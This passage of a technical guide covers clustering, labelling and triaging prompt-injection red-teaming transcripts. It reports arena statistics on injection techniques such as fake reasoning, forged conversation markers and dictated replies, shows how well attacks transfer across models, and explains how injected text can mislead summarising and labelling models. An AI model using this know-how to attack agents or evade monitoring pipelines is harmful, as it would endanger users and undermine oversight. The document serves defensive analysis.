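Here tf(*t*, *c*) is the number of times word *t* occurs in cluster *c*, tf(*t*) is the number of times it occurs in all clusters, and *A* is the average number of words per cluster. Grootendorst calls this score class-based TF-IDF. A word scores highly in a cluster if it is common there and rare in the others.

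This works well for news articles but less well for attacks that share a template. In an invented example, three clusters contain 1,000 words each. The first contains requests to approve an invoice, the second requests to post a false review, and the third requests to forward a calendar. Every attack uses the same role-play template. The table shows the scores of four words in the invoice cluster, calculated with natural logarithms.

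| Word | Count in the cluster | Count in all three | Score | Score using the square root of the cluster count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| character | 40 | 120 | 89.3 | 14.1 |
| simulation | 30 | 90 | 74.8 | 13.7 |
| invoice | 15 | 15 | 63.2 | 16.3 |
| approve | 10 | 10 | 46.2 | 14.6 |

The two template words rank first, and would also rank first for the other two clusters. The logarithm lowers the score of words that occur everywhere, but a long template repeats its words often enough that they still rank first. Removing copies beforehand does not help if the team treats attacks with different requests as distinct, because the template then remains in all of them.

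BERTopic has a setting that reduces the influence of frequent words by taking the square root of each word's count in the cluster. In the example, this moves "invoice" and "approve" to the top. Another remedy is to leave the template's words out of the count. BERTopic's *Tips and tricks* recommends doing this with stop words, such as "the" and "of", but only after embedding and clustering, because the encoder needs complete sentences.

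Neither remedy suits every grouping. If the clusters represent techniques, a reviewer needs the words "character" and "simulation", and "invoice" is a distraction. Keyword lists also work badly when attackers express one idea in many ways. Forged instructions in one cluster might be called a notice, a memo, a directive or a policy, and each of these words may be too rare to make the list.

The usual quality scores can miss the template problem. Grootendorst measured topic coherence, which is high when the words in a list tend to occur together. Template words occur together in every copy, so a list of them would score well despite being useless. Low topic diversity is a better warning sign. Topic diversity is the number of different words across all the lists divided by the total number of entries. If three lists of ten words share six words and have no other overlap, the diversity is 18/30,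 or 0.6. BERTopic averaged about 0.85 on the 20 NewsGroups collection.

BERTopic can also reduce the number of topics by repeatedly merging the least common topic with the one most similar to it. This shortens the overview, but in a red-teaming collection it removes the rarest attacks from the overview first.

### What to put in a labelling prompt

Language models can turn a topic's keywords into a readable phrase. In *Generative AI for automatic topic labelling*, Kozlowski, Pradier and Benz had three models name BERTopic topics from 34,797 articles by biology professors in Switzerland. GPT-4o and GPT-4 mini named them correctly and precisely from the keywords alone. But if a template's words fill the keyword list, a model given only that list cannot recover the request.

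Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared keyword lists with written names as cluster labels in *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*. They took 15,000 papers from each of four fields and grouped each field's papers into roughly 100 clusters. Annotators looked at the leading papers and journals from a cluster and chose its label from four options. They chose correctly for 173 of 200 clusters when the options were keyword lists and for 166 when the options were written names.

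Keyword lists did surprisingly well here, but the result probably does not carry over to attacks. The annotators reported that they took longer with the lists and mostly looked for words that also appeared in the paper titles. That strategy fails when every list contains the same template words. The task was also easier than telling neighbouring clusters apart, because the three wrong options came from random clusters in the same field.

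In the same study, Murray and colleagues tested which parts of the prompt matter by removing one or more parts, generating new names and measuring the average cosine similarity between the old and new names. Telling the model to act as a librarian or listing the most common journals made little difference. The names changed most when the model received only the titles of the three most-cited papers, with similarities of 0.917 to 0.924. More of those names were too vague, often because these papers were not typical of their cluster. A red team would make the same mistake if it named each cluster from its most spectacular successful attacks, so choosing random members is safer.

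A model that names one cluster at a time can't tell whether it has used the same name for another. Murray and colleagues therefore check the whole set of names and regenerate any that fail one of these tests:

- The name has between 3 and 50 characters.
- No other cluster has the same name. If two do, the model replaces both.
- The name's embedding is closer to a summary of its own cluster than to a summary of any other.

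The new prompt lists the rejected name as one to avoid, and the process repeats up to ten times. The last test needs care with attack text because ordinary encoders mainly capture subject matter, so a name that describes the request well but gives the wrong technique may still pass.

Cluster names have no standard length. Kozlowski and colleagues prefer three words for research topics, while *Using LLM-Based Approaches to Enhance and Automate Topic Labeling* (2025) specifies two to five. An attack cluster may need more, because a useful name often has to include both the technique and the request.

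### How Clio names and arranges its clusters

Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024, is the most fully documented system that uses language models to label conversations. Tamkin and colleagues published its main prompts and settings, so other teams can copy most of the procedure.

A small model first writes an answer of at most two sentences to a question about each conversation, such as what the user is asking for. It leaves out names and other proper nouns to protect privacy. A red team using its own test data has less reason to omit them and may want to keep the names of tools and products the attacker targeted.

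The encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 turns each summary into a vector of 768 numbers, and k-means groups the vectors into clusters. Tamkin and colleagues do not disclose how many clusters they use, because an abuser could use that number to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then names each cluster. It receives 50 randomly chosen summaries from the cluster and the 50 outside summaries closest to the cluster's centre. The model writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, and the instructions require the name to distinguish the cluster from its neighbours.

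Showing the model non-members as well as members keeps the cluster name from being too broad. Suppose one cluster contains forged IT notices requesting a user's calendar, and the next contains forged IT notices requesting a password reset. A model given only each cluster's members could reasonably name both clusters "forged IT notices". If it also gets the password requests as counterexamples when naming the first cluster, it has to mention the calendar.

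However, contrasting clusters can also lead a model to describe a distinction that does not exist. K-means may split a continuous range of attacks at an arbitrary point, and a model told to explain the difference between the resulting clusters will usually give an explanation. Miller and Alexander's matching test can expose these false distinctions.

Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, one level at a time:

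1. It embeds each cluster's name and description, then uses k-means to form neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters. This keeps each list short enough for the model to process.
2. For each neighbourhood, the model proposes broader categories. It also receives the nearest clusters from outside the neighbourhood, so that a theme on the border is not counted twice or missed.
3. The model merges similar proposals from different neighbourhoods.
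4. The model assigns each cluster to the best category. Clio shuffles the list of categories each time, in case the model favours those near the top.
5. The model renames each category based on the clusters it has received, since the proposed name may no longer fit.

The number of categories shrinks by the same factor at each level. If *n*(base) is the number of clusters at the bottom, *n*(top) the number at the top and *L* the number of levels, the factor is

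(*n*(top) / *n*(base))^(1 / (*L* − 1))

For 1,000 clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, the ratio between successive levels is 0.01^(1/2), or 0.1, so the middle level has about 100 categories. Tamkin and colleagues also tried building the hierarchy with HDBSCAN and other standard algorithms, but got worse results.

Above the bottom level, this design gives the model only names and descriptions to work from, so an error at the bottom can spread upwards. In one test on synthetic conversations, Clio placed many questions about geopolitics in a category for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. The category's name was technically correct but useless to anyone looking for political content.

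#### Cost

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81 at 2024 prices. Nearly all of that is for writing the summaries. Naming the clusters costs $3.75 and building the hierarchy costs $0.06.

The last two figures look too low for the procedure they describe. With the estimate's 1,000 clusters and 100-token summaries, giving the model 100 summaries per cluster would take about 10 million input tokens, but the estimate allows 1 million. At $3 per million, the 10 million input tokens alone would cost $30. The hierarchy estimate allows 18,000 input tokens, or 18 per cluster, although the model has to read a list of categories each time it assigns a cluster. A more realistic total is probably around $80, which is still less than a tenth of a cent per conversation.

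#### Later uses

Anthropic has also used Clio to study AI's role in the economy. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that the company sampled about a million conversations and kept only those about work.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to some outside researchers. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR. Each group wrote its own questions and received cluster names and counts for roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, but not the conversations themselves.

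The pilot's results depended heavily on how the questions were worded. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations, where they could check the answers against the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, which are less casual. Anthropic removed the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that faulty wording had distorted them. A red team should test its questions on a sample of its own transcripts, since a public jailbreak collection may contain different attacks.

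Anthropic has published the clusters from the pilot, which describe users' requests but are a poor source of information about techniques. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), staff left in most descriptions of misuse but redacted those that explained how users got around safeguards.

### From 150,000 tags to 27 techniques

The organisers of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena wanted a short list of techniques they could use to label every attempt. Dziemian and colleagues first had Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively small and fast model, list and describe up to eight techniques in each submission. This produced more than 150,000 tags, or just over two for each of the 67,634 submissions.

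The organisers embedded the descriptions with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and sorted them into nearly 1,000 clusters with k-means. Gemini 3 Flash named and described each cluster from ten randomly chosen tags. A larger model, Gemini 3 Pro, condensed the names into a short list, which the organisers inspected and edited by hand. The final list has 27 techniques, although the paper's appendix gives the number as 25. A model then labelled all the attempts with these techniques.

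| | Clio | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Text embedded | One summary per conversation | Up to eight technique descriptions per submission |
| Examples used to name a cluster | 50 members and 50 non-members | 10 members |
| Final result | A hierarchy of clusters | A flat list of 27 techniques |
| Groups per transcript | One at each level | About four |

If a tenth of a cluster's tags describe a different technique, a sample of only ten has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of including none of them. With 50 examples, the chance is about 0.5%. The arena's method also includes no examples from outside the cluster, so many of the 1,000 names were probably near-repeats.

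These faults matter less in the arena than they would in Clio, which gives each conversation the name of its cluster. The arena's organisers used the clusters only to draft the list of techniques, then had the model label the attempts directly. A bad cluster name could therefore leave a technique off the list, but it could not directly mislabel thousands of attempts. The merging step removed the repeats.

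Allowing several techniques per attempt also avoids a problem with Clio, which puts each conversation in a single cluster. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic, yet each receives only one description. Attacks mix techniques much more often than conversations mix topics, judging by the arena's average of four techniques.

That average is a little suspicious because it is nearly double the number of tags per submission in the first round. A fixed list may have led the model to include techniques it had omitted earlier, or to apply every tag that seemed plausible. Checking a sample by hand would show which explanation is right.

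The finished list let the organisers compare success rates. The table gives six of the techniques in general terms.

| Technique | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reasoning presented as the agent's own | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| Instructions to stop thinking critically | 13,494 | 4.1% |
| Promises of reward or threats of punishment | 6,575 | 4.0% |
| Fake markers that suggest a new part of the conversation | 56,603 | 4.0% |
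| Exact wording for the agent's reply | 28,764 | 3.9% |
| Invented earlier messages from the user or agent | 56,909 | 3.7% |

The order of the first four is not reliable. The 4.3% figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 4.0% to 4.6%, and repeated attempts by the same contestants make the real uncertainty larger. The categories also overlap, because someone who invents earlier messages will often use fake markers to separate them. Many attempts presumably count towards both rows.

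All six rates are close to the overall rate of 3.2%, whereas the rates for different models range from 0.5% to 8.5%. The model under attack is therefore a much better predictor of the outcome than which of these six techniques the attacker used. Narrower categories might be more informative, because only one technique ranked in the top three for more than one of the three agent settings (using tools, writing code and operating a screen).

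### Building categories without embeddings

A language model can also read transcripts and propose categories directly. The analyst can ask it for categories of technique, and so doesn't need to work out whether an encoder's embeddings mainly reflect the request or the technique.

The main difficulty is the size of the collection. At 1,000 tokens each, the arena's 271,588 attempts contain about 272 million tokens, far more than a model can process at once. A sample is easier to handle, but Grootendorst warns that a model given only a subset often misses uncommon topics. If 50 of the arena's attempts used a certain technique, a random sample of 1,000 attempts would have an 83% chance of missing them all.

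*Topic Modeling for Small Data using Generative LLMs* (2024) describes TopicGen, which processes all the documents in chunks. A language model proposes a set of topics for each chunk, and the program then merges the sets. Smaller chunks help because language models tend to make poor use of information in the middle of a long prompt.

In a large collection, merging the proposed categories becomes a clustering problem of its own. Splitting the arena's attempts into chunks of 200 would produce about 1,360 sets of proposals. At ten categories per set, that is about 13,600 names, many of which would describe the same thing in different words. The organisers had a similar problem with their 150,000 tags and solved it with embeddings.

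Skipping embeddings saves little money, since a model has to read every transcript once either way. The direct method makes most sense for a few hundred transcripts, or for a first draft of the categories that people then revise. Embeddings are more useful when the collection is so large that even the list of proposed names is too long for one prompt.

A team that already knows what it is looking for can skip clustering. With Transluce's Docent, or with Inspect Scout, which can read logs from the evaluation software Inspect, an analyst writes a question and a language model answers it for each agent transcript. This is a good way to find every attempt that used a forged system message, for example, but it will not reveal a technique nobody thought to ask about.

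Questions with fixed answers are also better for counting than open-ended clusters. Anthropic notes that two runs of its clustering on the same data give different clusters, so a difference in cluster size may be due to chance. It recommends measuring how common something is with fixed categories, then using open-ended clusters to see what each category contains. The arena's organisers instead used clusters to discover the categories, then fixed labels to count them. That order suits a new collection whose attack techniques are still unknown.

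### How names go wrong

#### Generic names

A name such as "attempts to bypass safety rules" fits almost every cluster in a red-teaming collection. Generic names are more common for harmful material than for ordinary conversations. When people checked Clio's names for conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, the most common fault was describing the harm too generally.

Some names are too general because the cluster is too broad, and rewriting the name will not help. If a cluster contains both forged notices and emotional stories, "attempts to manipulate an assistant" may be the most specific accurate name. The team then needs to split the cluster.

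#### Evasive and exaggerated names

A labelling model may also avoid describing harm because of its safety training. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that this evasiveness partly explains why Clio did worse on harmful synthetic conversations than on ordinary ones. Refusals at the summary stage are particularly damaging because they resemble each other, so their embeddings may form a cluster that mixes many unrelated attacks. A simple search for refusals before the embedding step would find most of them, and another model can then summarise those transcripts.

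Clio's prompts instruct the model to be specific about harmful subjects and to slightly prefer categories that clearly describe harm, in order to prevent evasive names. By 2026, Anthropic's guidance also warned that names can be more severe than the typical conversation in the cluster, with ordinary legal guidance becoming "uncredentialed legal advice". In a red-teaming collection, a cluster of mild insults could get a name that suggests violent threats because a few members contained them.

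Names are a poor basis for ranking clusters by severity. A team can record severity as a separate facet for each transcript, then show the cluster's severity range next to its name.

#### Forced answers

A model that has to answer a question about every transcript will answer even when there is nothing to report. Anthropic gives the example of asking for a criticism of the assistant's behaviour, which produces criticisms even of conversations where the assistant behaved well. Asking which technique an attacker used has the same flaw, because some people request something harmful without any disguise. The question needs an option such as "no technique". Otherwise the model will label these plain requests as role plays or forged notices, making both look more common than they are.

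#### Instructions to the labelling model

The models that summarise transcripts and name clusters may follow instructions that attackers wrote in the transcripts. In 28,764 of the arena's attempts, more than one in ten, the attacker dictated what the agent should tell the user. A summarising model could copy that wording into its summary and describe a successful attack as a routine email check. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows that instructions in planted conversations can pass through the summarising model and reach the one that names the clusters.

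Separating the transcript from the instructions helps, but attackers forge this kind of boundary. It is safer to give the model a narrow task with a fixed output format and to check the result against evidence that the attacker's text cannot change. For an agent attack, a program can attach the logged tool name and arguments to the summary. If the summary describes a routine email check but the log shows that the agent forwarded a calendar to an outside address, a person should read the transcript.

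## Keeping rare but important transcripts in view

The most serious of the eight invented transcripts is T8, in which an attack hidden in a spreadsheet switches off a hospital patient's allergy alert. It is also the easiest to lose, because most methods for shortening a reading list are better at representing common transcripts than rare ones.

### How T8 disappears

A real collection might contain 300 other attempts that put T8's long template in a spreadsheet cell but ask for something trivial, such as changing the cell's colour. A program that compares whole texts will probably merge all 301. If it keeps one at random as the representative, T8 has a 1 in 301 chance of being chosen. If it keeps the text closest to the group's average, T8 has almost no chance, because the average reflects the trivial requests.

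Pan argues in *The Near-Duplicate Filter That Took Your Only Hard Example With It* that merging near-duplicates is a decision about what to keep, although teams treat it as cleaning, and that rare examples are most at risk. But duplicate removal always keeps a transcript that has no close match, so the risk is limited to rare transcripts that look like common ones.

K-means might put T8 in a cluster with 400 ordinary attacks on office spreadsheets. A reviewer who opens ten of them at random has a 2.5% chance of reading it. The cluster's name is unlikely to reveal T8 either. Clio's naming model receives a sample of 50 summaries per cluster, so it has a 12.5% chance of seeing T8's. Even if it does, its prompt calls for a name that reflects most of the summaries. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that k-means can group rare topics poorly. When people checked Clio's clusters, they found that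 an average of only 3% of the conversations did not clearly belong, but those could be the unusual ones.

HDBSCAN may leave T8 as a noise point. This is better than hiding it in a cluster, provided somebody reads the noise. There can be a lot to read. *Form Without Function* (2026) analysed text from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. HDBSCAN put 206 entries into ten clusters and left the other 381, or 64.9% of the total, as noise. If the arena's 8,648 successes had the same proportion of noise, a summary of the clusters would leave out about 5,600 of them.

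A minimum cluster size can hide whole families of attacks as well as single ones. With the minimum of 15 that Zymet and colleagues used, 14 versions of T8 could not form a cluster of their own. Two of the arena's five shared templates, with 11 and 6 successful attacks, would also be too small.

Clio has a stricter size limit in its ordinary mode. It discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, since a description of a tiny group could identify the people in it. A model then removes clusters whose descriptions contain private information. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off both filters, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. Clio would therefore keep a cluster containing only T8 in a safety investigation, though it would discard it in the ordinary mode.

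Even so, Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse". The abuse it has caught was spread across many conversations. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, and only the pattern across them showed that somebody was coordinating the accounts. T8 shows the problem in a single transcript, with no wider pattern to find, so a red team needs to check individual transcripts as well as review clusters.

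### What a random sample finds

Reading a random sample avoids all these algorithms, but it rarely finds anything rare. Suppose 5 of 50,000 transcripts are critical. A sample of 500 includes each of them with a probability of 1%, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049

The table gives the results for larger samples, with reading time at two minutes per transcript.

| Transcripts read | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding all five | Reading time |
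|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.9% | almost zero | 17 hours |
| 5,000 | 41% | 0.001% | 167 hours |
| 22,500 | 95% | 1.8% | 750 hours |
| 30,000 | 99% | 7.8% | 1,000 hours |
| 49,500 | almost 100% | 95% | 1,650 hours |

A common rule of thumb is to divide 3 by the rate to get the sample size for 95% confidence of finding at least one example. Here that gives 30,000 transcripts, but the rule assumes that the same transcript can come up twice. A reviewer who never reads a transcript twice needs about 22,500, still nearly half the collection.

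If all five critical transcripts use the same trick, finding one may be enough. If they show five different problems, the team has to read almost the whole collection to find them all. If T8 is the only critical transcript, the team has to read 95% of the collection to have a 95% chance of finding it.

### Attacks that beat the most robust model

Rarity is sometimes a sign of value. Only about 60 of the arena's roughly 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 contest models and two others to see which attacks carry over to other models. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models.

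Attacks that had beaten weaker models rarely worked on more robust ones. Those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, but 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 succeeded on Opus 4.5 between 1% and 5% of the time, and only those that had beaten Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on it more than 10% of the time.

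Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack which overcomes strong safety training exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. The evidence is limited, because there are only 44 such attacks and contestants could adapt what had worked on one model for use on another. If someone developed an attack on a weak model and refined it until it beat Opus, it is not surprising that it still works on weak models. Either way, a developer deciding what to fix first would want those 44 near the top of the list.

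The 44 attacks that beat Opus would be easy to miss. They make up 1.6% of the rerun attacks, so a random sample of 100 would have nearly a one in five chance of including none. They also may not look unusual, since an attack that beats Opus can be worded much like hundreds that failed. To find them reliably, a team has to record the target model with each transcript and sort by it.

The organisers' selection of the 2,679 attacks gave rare successes some protection. They took up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, which limited Gemini 2.5 Pro, against which roughly 1,700 attacks had succeeded, to a few hundred places. Opus's share rose from about 0.7% of all successes to 1.6% of the set. However, the organisers published only 95 attacks, all of which beat Qwen and did not transfer to any closed model. That is a sensible precaution, but a team studying only the public attacks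 will see none of the 44 that beat Opus.

### Scoring severity before removing anything

The most useful safeguard is to give every transcript a severity score before any step can hide it. Clio has a model rate how concerning each conversation is, from 1 (completely harmless) to 5 (needs immediate review). On 200 conversations, half of which Anthropic's safety tools had flagged, the model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings. Based on the cost estimate for Clio's summaries, scoring 50,000 short transcripts would cost about $22 at 2024 prices.

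A good correlation does not guarantee that the worst cases get high scores. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compares a built-in model judge with exhaustive human review of agents that handle transactions. The judge caught well under a quarter of what people found. In one batch of 100 rounds, the automatic check reported no failures, while the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The judge had often described such defects in its written comments, but its scoring categories did not cover them and the pass-or-fail decision did not depend on the comments. A red team should therefore keep the scorer's explanation as well as the score, and include a category for serious harm that fits nowhere else.

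To score T8 correctly, the scorer needs the tool call and a description of what the action would do in a hospital. It should also score the intended harm separately from whether the attack worked, because a failed attempt to switch off an allergy alert may succeed on the next model.

Even a poor scorer is far better than random sampling if the list it produces is short enough to read. A scorer with only a 20% chance of catching each critical transcript will catch at least one of the five 67% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. At 80%, it will almost certainly catch at least one, but it will catch all five only a third of the time. The independence assumption matters because a scorer that does not detect medical harm will miss every case like T8.

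Using two different scorers helps expose shared mistakes of this kind. Tamkin and colleagues compared the average concern score in each cluster with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged its conversations. The two generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the disagreements showed that the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit content.

Averages are suitable for comparing classifiers, but not for finding T8. If T8 scores 5 and the other 399 transcripts in its cluster score 1, the cluster's average is 1.01. Listing each cluster's highest score and how many of its transcripts score 4 or 5 would bring T8 to the top.

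### Merging without losing the worst case

Once transcripts have severity scores, the program can avoid merging those that differ in outcome, target model or severity. T8 would then stay separate from the 300 requests to change a cell's colour, however similar the wording. If the scorer has wrongly given T8 a low score, comparing tool names and arguments may still keep it separate.

The rule makes the reading list longer. With the eight transcripts, it separates the failures T4 and T7 from the successful T3 and T1, which leaves seven groups instead of five. In the larger arena collection, the most common template worked against nine models, so it would need at least nine representatives.

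A team can avoid most of this drawback by linking the groups instead of merging them. The reading list then has one line for the template, showing its highest severity, the models it worked against and the number of failures. A reviewer can open any of the linked groups from that line.

When a group needs a single representative, it should be the most severe member. Among equally severe members, a successful attack is better than a failed one, and one that beat a robust model is better than one that beat a weak model. Pan warns against letting the program keep the shortest text, or the first one it finds, by default. Readers may mistake the most severe member for a typical one, so it helps to show a randomly chosen member beside it.

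Grouping near-duplicates doesn't require deleting any of them. At about 40 kilobytes for a 10,000-token transcript, all 271,588 arena attempts would take up around 11 gigabytes. Controlling access is a greater burden than storage, because the archive is a collection of working attacks. But a reviewer can undo a bad merge only if the archive contains every member of the cluster, not just its representative.

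Pan also recommends reporting how many examples remain in each category after duplicate removal, since a single figure for the whole collection can hide a large loss in one category. For attack transcripts, the natural categories are target model, scenario and severity. If duplicate removal cuts the collection by 28% but the hospital scenarios by 90%, someone should check which hospital transcripts it merged.

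### Ranking the noise points

Two-thirds of a collection is too much noise to read in full, so reviewers need to know where to start. HDBSCAN comes with an outlier score called GLOSH, short for Global-Local Outlier Scores based on Hierarchies. It measures how isolated a transcript is compared with the most crowded part of the cluster nearest to it in the hierarchy. Ghosh, Naldi and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Parameter-free Outlier Detection using HDBSCAN\* Outlier Profiles*, define it as

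score = (*λ*max − *λ*) / *λ*max

Here *λ* is the transcript's density, which is 1 divided by its core distance, and *λ*max is the highest density in the cluster. The score simplifies to 1 minus the ratio of the cluster's smallest core distance to the transcript's own. It is 0 for the densest transcript and approaches 1 for a very isolated one.

The seven transcripts from the clustering example, with their positions on a line and their core distances, have these scores:

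| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 25 |
| Core distance | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Smallest core distance in its cluster | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Score | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.93 |

G correctly stands out. It joins the hierarchy only when all seven transcripts form one cluster, so its score compares it with B. D is twice as isolated as A but has the same score because its whole group is more spread out. Piekenbrock's *glosh*, the manual page for a version in the programming language R, describes the comparison in terms of how long clusters last as the density threshold rises. In that version too, a score close to 1 indicates an outlier.

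When each transcript is compared with its own neighbourhood, hdbscan's *Outlier Detection* shows that points on the edge of a very dense cluster also get high scores, even when they are close enough to belong to it. Much-copied templates form such clusters. If the copies have a core distance of 0.01 and a slightly edited version has one of 0.05, the edited version scores 0.8. A new attack in a loose group might have a core distance of 0.6, compared with 0.3 for the group's most crowded member, and would score only 0.5. Removing copies first prevents most of these false alarms.

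Copies can also make a rare attack look common. If one contestant submits five reworded versions of T8, each has four close neighbours. With minimum samples set to 2, all five have small core distances, as transcripts in a dense cluster do.

This setting can have a large effect. Ghosh and colleagues planted artificial outliers in a collection of text documents and counted how many ranked among the highest-scoring documents. GLOSH found none of the outliers scattered far from the rest of the data when minimum samples was set to 5, 10 or 25, and all of them when it was set to 50 or 100. The results were the same for outliers planted in small clumps.

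To fix this, they compute the scores for every setting from 2 up to about 100 and pick the one where the scores stop fluctuating as the setting rises. With a shortcut, this takes about as long as running HDBSCAN twice. On the text collection, they found every planted outlier of both kinds using the chosen setting.

Reviewers also need a cut-off. The hdbscan example takes the top 10% of scores, but that would be 5,000 transcripts in a collection of 50,000. Ghosh and colleagues sort the scores and look for the bend where the scores begin to rise steeply. On the text collection, taking everything above the bend caught all the clumped outliers, though only about a quarter of the flagged documents were planted. A stricter cut-off gave fewer false alarms, but on some other datasets it missed many of the outliers closest to ordinary data. Ghosh and colleagues suggest the looser cut-off when missing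 an outlier is worse than a false alarm, which is usually true of severe attacks.

### Are most outliers junk?

Readers of raw logs may object that isolated transcripts are mostly truncated conversations, test messages and pasted nonsense. The evidence partly supports this. Planted outliers are easy to find because the experimenters put them far from the other data. When Ghosh and colleagues instead used real documents from an under-represented category of the same text collection, only 13% of GLOSH's top-ranked documents were from that category. The best of the five methods compared reached 20%. The test took as many top-ranked documents as there were outliers, so GLOSH also missed 87% of the outliers.

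*Hodoscope* (2026) gives a further reason for doubt. It looks for misbehaviour by AI agents by finding actions that are much more common in one group of agents than in others. The paper also tests HDBSCAN, clustering the other groups' actions and ranking the first group's actions by how badly they fit those clusters. Even with the cluster size tuned using the correct answers, HDBSCAN ranked the misbehaviour 4th on one test set and 20th on another, while *Hodoscope*'s own method ranked it 1st and 4th. On the third test set, HDBSCAN did worse than random selection. Misbehaviour can be common within its own group, where it forms a dense cluster that no outlier score will flag. A red team could similarly compare attacks that beat its most robust model with attacks on its other models, or this month's collection with last month's.

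Points that a clustering algorithm labels as noise can still contain meaningful groups. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) describes a study of university students in which DBSCAN labeled about a quarter of the cohort as noise. When the researchers clustered those students separately, they found at least two distinct, cohesive minority groups. Attack transcripts are very different data, but clustering the noise again takes little effort and may reveal a small family of transcripts that the first run missed.

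The objection also rests on too high a standard. In the earlier example, 1 transcript in 10,000 is critical, so a reviewer reading at random needs an average of about 333 hours to find each one. If 1 in 100 of the top-ranked outliers were critical, the average would fall to just over three hours, even though 99% of the reading would still be junk. The objection is valid against relying on isolation alone, so it is better to read the high-severity transcripts first, wherever the clustering put them, and then use outlier scores to choose which low-severity ones to check.

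### Spreading the sample

Reviewers who can read only a fixed number of transcripts can improve their chance of finding rare, critical ones by spreading their reading over the clusters. Suppose the 50,000 transcripts form 1,000 clusters and the five critical ones are all in a cluster of 20. Reading one random transcript per cluster finds a critical one 25% of the time, compared with 9.6% for a simple random sample of 1,000.

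But if each of the five is in a different cluster of 500, the same plan finds one only 1% of the time. Sampling by cluster makes it harder to find rare cases inside large clusters, even though it helps with small groups, so reviewers need to read more than one transcript from each large cluster. The extra transcripts can be the ones furthest from the cluster's centre, where T8 would probably be if it were grouped with the ordinary spreadsheet attacks.

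Another method, max-min selection, spreads the sample by distance and doesn't use clusters. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, used it to choose 35 varied persona prompts from a pool of 65 as starting material for an automated attack. Their program first picks the prompt furthest from the average embedding. It then repeatedly adds the prompt that is furthest from its nearest already chosen prompt, until it has 35.

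The average position of transcripts A to G is 8.7, so the first choice is G, which is farthest from it at position 25. The second is A, which is 25 away from G. F is third because it is 12 from G and 13 from A, and every other remaining transcript is less than 12 from one of them. These three choices cover both groups and the isolated transcript. A random sample of three would include G only 43% of the time.

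Choosing 500 transcripts from 50,000 this way takes about 25 million comparisons, which is quick. But max-min selection favors outliers, so a corrupted log may be among its first choices. And if the encoder gives T8 almost the same embedding as the 300 trivial spreadsheet attacks, the method will treat T8 as already covered. Running the selection separately within each severity level reduces both problems, since most corrupted logs should score low and T8 should not.

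Finally, someone should read a random sample of the transcripts that the process removed. If a team reads 300 of 45,000 discarded transcripts and finds no severe ones, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the discarded transcripts are severe. There could still be some 450 severe transcripts among them, and the audit has almost no chance of finding T8. But it can catch systematic mistakes. For example, if the severity scorer gives low scores to everything in Portuguese, and a few per cent of the discarded transcripts are severe attacks in that language, the sample will almost certainly reveal the problem in about ten hours of reading.

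## Testing whether the clusters mean anything to reviewers

K-means returns as many clusters as a team asks for, even if the transcripts don't fall into natural groups, and a language model will give each cluster a plausible name. Before relying on the clusters, the team needs to check whether people see the same groups in the transcripts and whether the names would lead a reviewer to the right clusters.

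### Why internal scores are not enough

An internal score, such as the silhouette score, judges clusters using only the embeddings. Take a transcript whose average distance to the other members of its cluster is *a*, and whose average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster is *b*. Its score is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

Scores run from −1 to 1, and a clustering's score is the average over all its transcripts.

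Suppose an encoder separates languages more strongly than techniques. If a team splits a collection into English and Portuguese, a typical transcript might have *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.6, for a score of 0.83. If the team splits it by technique instead, the distances might be 0.35 and 0.40, for a score of 0.13. A team that wanted to group transcripts by technique would choose the wrong clustering if it relied on the score. The score is computed from the same embeddings that produced the clusters, so the team cannot use it to find out whether those embeddings measure the wrong thing. Leftover copies also inflate the score, because a cluster of identical texts has *a* = 0 and scores 1, the maximum.

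Internal scores can also disagree with each other. In *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs*, Islam (2026) clustered 20,000 X posts about veganism with HDBSCAN, then tried two ways of refining the clusters. One used only embeddings, while the other also had GPT-4o discard any cluster whose summary did not fit its members. The table includes the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares each cluster's spread with its distance from the cluster it is most easily confused with. A lower index is better.

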